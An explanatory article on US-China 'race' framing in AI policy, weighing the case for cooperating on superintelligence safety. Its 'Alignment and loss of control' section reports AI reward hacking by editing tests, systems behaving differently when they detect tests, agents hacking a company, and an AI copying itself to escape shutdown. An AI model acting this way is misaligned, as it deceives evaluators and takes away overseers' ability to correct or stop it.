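# Race framing in AI and the case for US-China cooperation on superintelligence safety

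## The argument for cooperation and the terms it uses

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one will win and the others will lose. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the United States "must stay ahead" of China. But Frudd also reports that both men announced that day that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed on some limits to the technology.

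Bessent saw no conflict between the two messages. He said the rule that a human must take part in any major military operation has "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Critics of race framing think the two are harder to separate. In their view, talk of a race makes the governments more hostile and encourages developers to skimp on precautions. It also spoils the chance to cooperate against a danger to both countries, AI that is far more capable than people and that nobody can correct or stop.

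### Superintelligence, in two senses

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A superintelligent system would outdo the best chemists at chemistry and the best negotiators at negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligent system might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

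The usual milestone on the way to superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. One route from AGI to superintelligence is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Nobody knows when or whether this will happen. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect AGI within a decade.

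The US government uses "Super Intelligence" much more broadly than researchers use "superintelligence". In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which gives the new terms the existing federal definition of "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A spam filter probably meets that definition. Officials seem to use the term seriously. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes how a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary whether an AI error had caused a nationwide halt to flights, and the secretary first corrected the reporter's vocabulary. So "whoever wins SI wins" is a claim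 about AI in general, and an agreement on "SI" may have nothing to do with superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that looks like what they want, and the reward is only a stand-in for the real goal. If a company rewards a coding agent each time its program passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the reward by writing a good program or by editing the tests. Rendall and colleagues compare the problem to the sorcerer's apprentice, who got what he asked for but not what he wanted. They say current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the investigations into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

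A second difficulty, which is harder to test for, is that developers can see what a system does during training but not why it does it. Two systems with different goals can behave identically in training and then differently in use. Leading systems can now often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

People can manage a misaligned AI system as long as they can notice the fault, switch the system off and retrain it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, operators might shut a system down and then discover that it has copied itself to machines they do not own. A sufficiently capable system would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown under almost any goal, because being switched off would keep it from achieving that goal.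 This argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious, and the harm to people could be a by-product. Rendall and colleagues illustrate this with an image from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which someone building a hydroelectric plant floods an anthill without hating ants.

How likely this is remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found no basis for extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Some senior people in the industry are nonetheless worried. VOA reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

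### The security dilemma and decisive strategic advantage

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. For example, the United States might build a huge data centre to defend its networks against cyberattacks. Chinese planners cannot see what runs on the chips, which could also run attacks, so they might build a bigger one, and American planners would take that as confirmation of their fears. AI is more prone to this dilemma than most weapons because even its developers struggle to measure its abilities, whereas intelligence services can count planes and missiles.

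The two sides ultimately fear a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant superiority large enough for "complete world domination". This is much more than a lead, which is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next. A country whose models are six months ahead of its rival's has a lead, but it might have a decisive advantage if its AI could find and destroy all of the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, cancelling out the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could do this, because the rival could take countermeasures.

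Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody speaks of a race for GDP. If AI gives its leader no decisive advantage, the loser can catch up later, so losing is much less frightening.

### Two distinctions

Safety work, such as developing a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its testers, lowers the chance that an AI system does harm. Capability work, such as a larger training run, increases what the system can do. Some work does both. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product and possibly a better weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument that capability work also helps safety, with alignment research advancing mainly because researchers get more powerful systems to study.

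Rivalry between companies also differs from rivalry between states. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) noted that industry laboratories were competing for a small pool of researchers while governments, including China's, were announcing ambitions for global leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for staff and customers if China stopped all its AI work. A government can bind every company on its territory with the same rule, but no higher authority can bind Washington and Beijing. The two rivalries also reinforce each other. For instance, OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race against China.

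### Six premises

The case for cooperation draws on all of these ideas, and it breaks down into six premises.

1. Race framing raises hostility. If American leaders say that the winner takes everything, Chinese leaders have reason to fear an American win and to speed up. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if this way of talking takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

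2. Hostility and haste raise the risk of losing control. Building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely, so a developer who dreads coming second has a motive to leave the safety work out. Rivals also keep secrets from each other, which makes joint research and public debate harder.

3. Unsafe AI harms every developer. When a rival's missile programme fails, that is usually good news. A rival's loss of control over a superintelligent system would be a catastrophe for everyone, since nothing would keep the system inside the country that built it.

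4. Rivals can share some safety work without strengthening each other. The standard precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that hinders unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A lock does not make the bomb any bigger.

5. Each side can check well enough whether the other keeps an agreement. This is the premise about which the advocates themselves have most doubts. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors little to inspect. The contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. As for the November understanding on military AI, neither government has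 said how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

6. Both governments have reason to take part. Neither wants to lose control of its own systems or to suffer from the other's failure. Bessent himself said in November that the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting also spoke of keeping AI under human control, though Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that it did not mention limits on military systems.

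Someone can reject one of these claims and keep much of the case. Even if Chinese leaders ignore American speeches, haste could still make AI more dangerous, because companies hurry for their own reasons. If verification is hopeless, a joint limit on the size of training runs would reward whoever cheated, but a laboratory could still publish a solution to an alignment problem without inspecting anyone. The case depends much more on the claim that unsafe AI harms every developer. If it harmed only the careless developer, the United States would have little reason to help China be careful.

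### Three positions

Those who want cooperation now differ widely over how much they want. Rendall and colleagues would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety, and they think that safety research by one country alone would help if it shares the results. Others propose an international agency or a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted for a country whose opponent is certain to race, but they deny that anyone has this certainty and add that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

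A second camp would secure an American lead first and negotiate afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute four assumptions to those who favour racing: AGI is feasible soon, it gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, national security depends on who controls it, and some other country is racing or will race. The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on the coming decade of AI reportedly influenced US policy circles. Like the advocates of early cooperation, he took misalignment seriously, but he thought a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safe and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

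The third camp doubts that superintelligence is near enough, or well enough defined, to guide policy. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The sceptics also criticise both of the other camps. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it and weakens the case for regulating the companies that build it. If that is right, people who warn of superintelligence to promote cooperation may be increasing the rivalry they want to reduce.

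### How the criticism of race talk developed

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage collaboration. Holland Michel (2023), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, listed the idea that AI development is a race among states as one of four core assumptions of AI policy that deserved a challenge. The race framing nevertheless entered official advice in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That December, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argued that these assumptions make a race self-defeating, because it would raise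 the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took a similar approach in July 2025 and concluded that racing is not in the interest of even the likely winner. Both then joined Rendall for the October 2026 paper, which addresses scholars of international relations, a field that has mostly studied narrow, single-purpose AI. The three discuss loss of control alongside two older dangers of arms races, being overtaken and starting a war, and contend that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

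## Is there a race to superintelligence?

Whether China is racing depends on what counts as a race. People use the word for at least four kinds of competition, and a country can take part in one without the others. Companies compete for customers and staff. Countries compete to put AI to use throughout their economies. In an arms race, each side builds up its military AI because the other side does. The race to superintelligence that frightens people is the fourth kind, in which whoever first reaches some level of AI dominates everyone else from then on.

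### Races without a finish line

Commercial competition, which doesn't require any belief in superintelligence, is the easiest kind to find. American and Chinese companies offer rival products at low prices, and customers switch between them. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, most of China's leading models are free to download and their makers sell services around them, while most of the top American models are closed and cost money to use. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that his company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he called "fast and cheap".

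In a contest over adoption, governments would plan more for widespread use of AI than for the most capable model, and both the US and China have such plans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported in spring 2026 that David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI czar, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". China's AI+ Initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and scientific research, and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai are expanding their robotaxi services to cities around the world. The country that comes second in such a contest still gets richer from its own AI and may come first in some fields. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* notes that the United States has long led in large-scale cloud AI and China in surveillance technology.

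In an arms race, one side builds up in response to a build-up by the other. The American response is well documented. Transformer traces American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Two years later a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

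The evidence for a Chinese military response is weaker. Wong (2025) reports in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI". However, Xi said this at a meeting on the economy and did not name the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have no equivalent in AI yet. Even a full arms race need not have a winner. Contributors to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describe military AI as an accumulation of dangerous capabilities "with no fixed endpoint". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that both sides can end up worse off in absolute terms, even if one gains power relative to the other.

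### What American leaders say

American politicians of both parties talk about a race but rarely say which one they mean. The most explicit call for a race with a finish line came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. People in the Biden administration reportedly had similar views. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good.

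In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead the development of AI. At a Senate hearing that May, Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects these statements, along with a House Republican's remark that the two countries are in an "arms race" for AI.

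The first line of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance in AI". Transformer interprets the plan as seeking dominance through wide adoption of American technology, and several of Trump's officials and advisers did not think AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had nearly disproved. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, instead thinks the strategy reflects a belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage.

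Trump's statements fit either reading. In September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to. By November he had replaced "AI" with "SI", but his administration uses "SI" for AI in general, so the change doesn't clarify what he thinks the race is for.

### Where the story came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who examined race narratives with Cave in 2018, makes the best-known case that the United States is not in a race to superintelligence with China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the narrative of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting geopolitical dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He bases his case on who promotes the narrative and on what China does.

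The Transformer article draws on a paper he co-wrote about the people who tell the story of an AI race. It recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for billions in government funding, telling US intelligence officials that China had already started its own Manhattan Project for AGI. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. In its submission on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal,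 from faster construction of data centres to wider government use of AI.

Government contracts gave some of these people another motive. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI by a wide margin. His company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Yet in November 2026 he wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior system.

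Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the race framing believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose, as interest groups have done with earlier foreign threats. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the wider literature, finds that the framing comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security.

All this explains why the race story spread, but a company that wants a contract can still be right about China. Sincere and self-interested promoters are also hard to tell apart, because people who really feared Chinese superintelligence would lobby for much the same budgets. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about China therefore needs evidence from China.

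### What China is doing

A government racing to build AGI or superintelligence would probably name it as a national goal, fund the most advanced systems, centralise computing power and keep its researchers and models at home. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. Transformer also reports that the state has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which had a single winner.

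Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably inadequate. Some leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that true AGI will need a body that can act on the physical world. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a turning point in history.

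Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote both the Wire China article and the paper behind the Transformer article, so these count as closer to one source than to three. He also relies on public evidence, which would not reveal a secret programme. But a secret programme on the scale of the American companies' efforts would need enormous data centres, which would be hard to hide.

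Chinese companies fit his account less well than the Chinese state does. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that AGI is now the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites this statement and lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said that they want to build AGI. Brookings calls Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, exceptions among Chinese developers, but they are important ones because their companies make some of China's best models. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not visibly racing, but they also point to an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

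Given Wu's statement, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies" looks too strong. It is more defensible to say that companies in both countries want AGI, that the American companies spend far more on it, and that neither government has yet behaved as if AGI were near. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers published the weights of many leading models, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which a government racing to build AGI first would be unlikely to do.

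### Spending, computing power and the gap

US companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese companies. In early 2026, a Brookings commentary put the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for that year at $650 billion. A later count in Tom's Hardware put their planned capital spending at about $725 billion. Comparable Chinese totals are harder to find. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI had raised, including from its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. This comparison gives a sense of scale but leaves out large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which can fund AI from their other businesses.

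The United States also leads in computing power. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic claims that democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute", which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the claim. But Brookings, which is much more skeptical of the American strategy, also expects Chinese developers to lag in computing power for the foreseeable future.

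People disagree more about how much this lead in computing power translates into a lead in capability. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, according to Brookings, although DeepSeek probably had far less computing power. Chinese developers have become good at using computing power efficiently. Alibaba, for example, stores the numbers inside its models less precisely, which can halve the memory they need with little loss of performance. American companies suspect that part of the result comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale with its models. Brookings thinks distillation explains only some of the performance, since Chinese laboratories also publish real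 innovations. The V3.2 comparison covers models from the second half of 2025, so the gap may be different now.

After the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, VOA reported. If he is right, the present calm is less reassuring. A country close behind has more reason to race than one hopelessly behind, and China might start if its leaders came to believe superintelligence was achievable.

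The shortage of chips also makes Chinese intentions harder to read. China would concentrate on efficiency and adoption whether it wanted only useful products or wanted superintelligence but could not get the chips. Beijing's import policy is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its companies' behaviour. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to favour its domestic chip industry. If it had expected the race to be decided within two or three years, it would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seems to be preparing for a long competition in which self-reliance matters more than speed.

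### Would a winner stay ahead?

Amadori and colleagues lay out the three-step reasoning of people who believe the race has a finish line. First, during an intelligence explosion, the leader's better AI systems help it improve faster, so its lead grows. Second, the leader turns that lead into military technology, such as a missile defence that stops a nuclear attack or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Third, it can use that technology to force every other country to stop its AI programme, which makes its dominance permanent. The leader also has to keep control of its own AI at each step.

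A growing lead is less decisive than it sounds if both countries' AI capabilities grow at the same rate. Suppose that each country's capability doubles every six months and that China is six months behind. If the United States scores 4 on some measure of capability, China scores 2. Two years later, the scores are 64 and 32. The gap has grown from 2 points to 32, but China is still six months behind and has half of America's capability. But if AI research sped up enough for capability to double every month, a six-month lead would give the United States 64 times China's capability. This is why the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner could argue that a lead of "mere months" might decide everything, and why people who expect slower progress find the idea far-fetched.

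Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would bring dominance. To dominate, a country might need AI at level 30 while its rival is stuck at level 15, and they give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also learn from the leader's products through distillation, or steal the leader's models. AI companies reach about level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers. As a last resort, a rival that expected permanent defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

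Even a large lead in AI might not produce a large lead in weapons. Military strength depends partly on the number of drones, ships and missiles a country has, and an AI system that designs a better drone still needs factories to build it. Rendall and colleagues note that brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect. Fearon's countermeasures would add to the delay, since a rival could move or hide its nuclear forces while the leader was still building its weapons. Rendall and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give such arguments, and suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligent system could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

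The track record so far favours the doubters. An Anthropic pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That has not happened yet, although the prediction was about later generations of models and could still come true. Nobody has tested the argument under the conditions most important to it, with AI doing nearly all of the research. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that China is already racing to that point. Better security could also make theft and distillation harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of their considerations is conclusive.

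They also argue, independently of the points about espionage and factories, that a country gains a decisive advantage only if someone in that country controls the AI. The runaway progress that could open an unbeatable lead would also leave the least time to make the systems safe, so the leader might lose control of them just as it pulled ahead, and nobody would win the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the stakes in a payoff table. The numbers show only which outcomes a country prefers, and the payoff of 1 when both countries race already accounts for the dangers of rushing.

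| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 if winning is decisive, 3 if that is doubtful | 1 |

If winning is decisive, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Once decisive victory is in doubt, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on their claim that a country that refrains from racing makes its rival substantially less likely to race.

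## Does calling it a race make the two sides more hostile?

The United States and China would be rivals even if nobody used the word "race". They disagree about Taiwan and trade, and each wants better military AI than the other. Critics of race framing claim that it makes this rivalry more hostile. Nobody can observe the same rivalry without the race talk, so the evidence has to come from experiments on individuals, opinion polls, an American scare over Soviet missiles and the events of 2026.

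Talk of an AI race could do harm in four ways. A rival may take it as a statement of intent and speed up its own AI development. Politicians may use it to resist regulation. Scientists and companies may stop sharing what they know. Leaders who want to cooperate may fear looking weak.

### When a rival takes the talk seriously

Suppose an American president says that whoever wins AI wins everything. If Chinese officials think he means it, those who already wanted a bigger AI programme have a better argument for it, and China spends more. American officials then cite the spending as proof that the race is real, and the president repeats his line to a more receptive audience.

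How much the speech matters depends on what the listener thinks a winner would gain. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, a country that considers winning decisive does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a rival's speech gives it no new reason to race. But suppose Chinese planners doubt that winning is decisive and worry about accidents, so they value racing against a restrained rival at only 2. The other payoffs stay the same: 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If these numbers measure how much the planners value each outcome, rather than just ranking the outcomes, holding back has the higher expected payoff when the chance of American restraint is above 50%. Planners who put that chance at 60% expect 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing. If American speeches lower their estimate to 40%, they expect 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from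 racing, so racing becomes the better choice.

So race talk is most dangerous when the listener is undecided. Chinese policy advisers, as Ó hÉigeartaigh describes them, are roughly in that position, since most doubt that AGI is close. By the same reasoning, people who are sure the winner will take everything have little reason to avoid race talk, because they expect the other side to race anyway.

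China's 2017 AI plan alarmed Washington. The plan stated an ambition for 2030, and American officials treated it as evidence of intent. Some Chinese scholars think American talk of a race has a similar effect in China. An essay on the website of CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that defining the relationship mainly as a race will "reinforce division and mistrust". This is one academic centre's view, though, and it doesn't show how China's leaders interpret American speeches.

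Chinese officials probably pay more attention to what the United States does than to what it says. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation feed each other, and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. A ban on advanced chips harms China far more than a speech does and is much better evidence of American intentions. But speeches help win support for such bans at home, and Beijing can learn from them what the bans are for. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese official could dismiss the part about innovation as ordinary business ambition, but could hardly dismiss the part about slowing rivals that way.

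### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Race talk can also weaken precautions without any reaction from China. Suppose a legislator proposes a bill requiring companies to test their models before release. Opponents reply that testing takes time, that China will use the time to catch up, and that a Chinese victory would be worse than anything the tests could prevent. If the legislator's colleagues accept this argument, they will reject or weaken the bill.

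Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He finds it in both countries but gives mostly American examples. Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned of authoritarian regimes using AI to strengthen their militaries. OpenAI has written that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would lose the race without the ban, but it did not become law.

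Abiri asks whether deregulation would help a country win the race, leaving aside whether there is one. He thinks it would help only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer, and he rejects all three claims. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protections for a temporary lead. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Deregulation would also make it easier for others to misuse AI, first for cyberattacks and disinformation and later for biological weapons, and would eventually leave governments without the tools to keep AGI under control.

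Abiri's point about short leads can also support the case against regulation. If a lead lasts only a few months, a rule that delays American models by a few months could hand it to China, and someone who expects AI to take over AI research soon would consider those months precious. The claim that regulation helps innovation is also weaker than Abiri suggests, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. Carmakers survived emission standards, but they were not trying to develop a technology that might build its own successor. Abiri's argument about misuse is stronger, since a country that drops its safeguards exposes itself to criminals and terrorists as well as to China.

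Much of the argument for racing comes from technology companies. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026), the paper behind the Transformer article, describes these companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the AI race. According to Transformer, many Silicon Valley leaders argue that the two countries are locked in a race, that China threatens the survival of American democracy, and that America must therefore win at all costs. The last step doesn't follow, because even a country facing a grave threat has to ask whether a particular sacrifice makes it safer. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar leap in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Anyone who accepts that ranking will treat loss of control as a smaller risk and judge a safety rule mainly by whether it helps the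 United States win.

American AI companies benefit from the race framing. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security goals a critical asset for these firms, which can use it to win support from their own government and perhaps from others. It is less clear how much the race argument has changed policy, because Republicans often oppose regulating industries in which nobody sees a race with China, and some would have opposed AI rules anyway.

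An experiment on American state legislators suggests that race talk has no special influence on politicians. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got a story about AI, some got expert information, and a control group got only background on the organisation. The emails stressed either technological competition or ethics. According to an account of the study republished on the website The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

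Stories raised engagement among legislators' offices by 34% over the control group, and expert information by 28%. The offices were just as interested in ethics as in competition, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this held regardless of party. Schiff and Schiff measured attention, through clicks and webinar attendance, and not how anyone would vote. They ran the study in late 2021, before ChatGPT, when legislators had heard much less about a race with China.

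### Secrecy and the fear of looking weak

If China is an opponent in a race, a laboratory that publishes a useful result helps China. Governments then have reason to restrict visas, joint projects and publications, and researchers who want security clearances or government contracts have reason to avoid Chinese colleagues. After a few years, neither side knows much about the other's precautions, and each assumes the worst. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) warned that the race narrative reduces precaution and dialogue whether or not it is true.

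Talk of a race has reduced openness less than one might expect. Chinese companies still publish their models even though American leaders talk of beating them, and American companies' secrecy so far seems to come more from commercial strategy than from fear of China. Joint institutions may be more fragile. In 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a group American technology companies set up to discuss AI's effects on society. Baidu left in 2020 as relations between the two countries worsened, though the timing alone doesn't show why.

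Race talk may also discourage leaders from proposing cooperation. A president who has described AI as a technology that benefits everyone can say that common safety tests with China would help both countries. But if he has described AI as a race with one winner, his opponents can say that anything China accepts must be good for China and therefore bad for America. If he expects this attack, he may never propose the tests, even if he wants them.

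The attack works better if voters distrust the other country, and rhetoric can produce that distrust. In *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, Schweinberger (2022) ran survey experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China. Participants in both countries reacted more strongly to claims that a trading partner had broken its promises than to claims that it had kept them. Claims of broken promises made the partner seem considerably less trustworthy and lowered support for trade cooperation, mostly regardless of which country the partner was. When Schweinberger varied several accusations at once, those about broken promises on military affairs and human rights also reduced support for trade, while those about the environment and culture mattered less.

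Schweinberger's study is the best experimental evidence that hostile words can make Americans and Chinese less willing to cooperate. However, she tested accusations of cheating, so her results apply more directly to claims that Chinese laboratories steal American models than to the statement that the two countries are in a race, which doesn't necessarily imply cheating.

### What experiments show about the word itself

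The classic experiment on labels used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. *The Name of the Game* (2004), by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, reports two versions of the experiment, one with American college students and one with Israeli pilots. Everyone played several rounds under the same rules, but the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others. About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game.

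People who knew the players predicted who would cooperate, but the players' reputations did not predict what they did. The predictors also badly underestimated the effect of the game's name. If the same is true of politics, officials who dismiss race talk as mere words may be underestimating its effect too.

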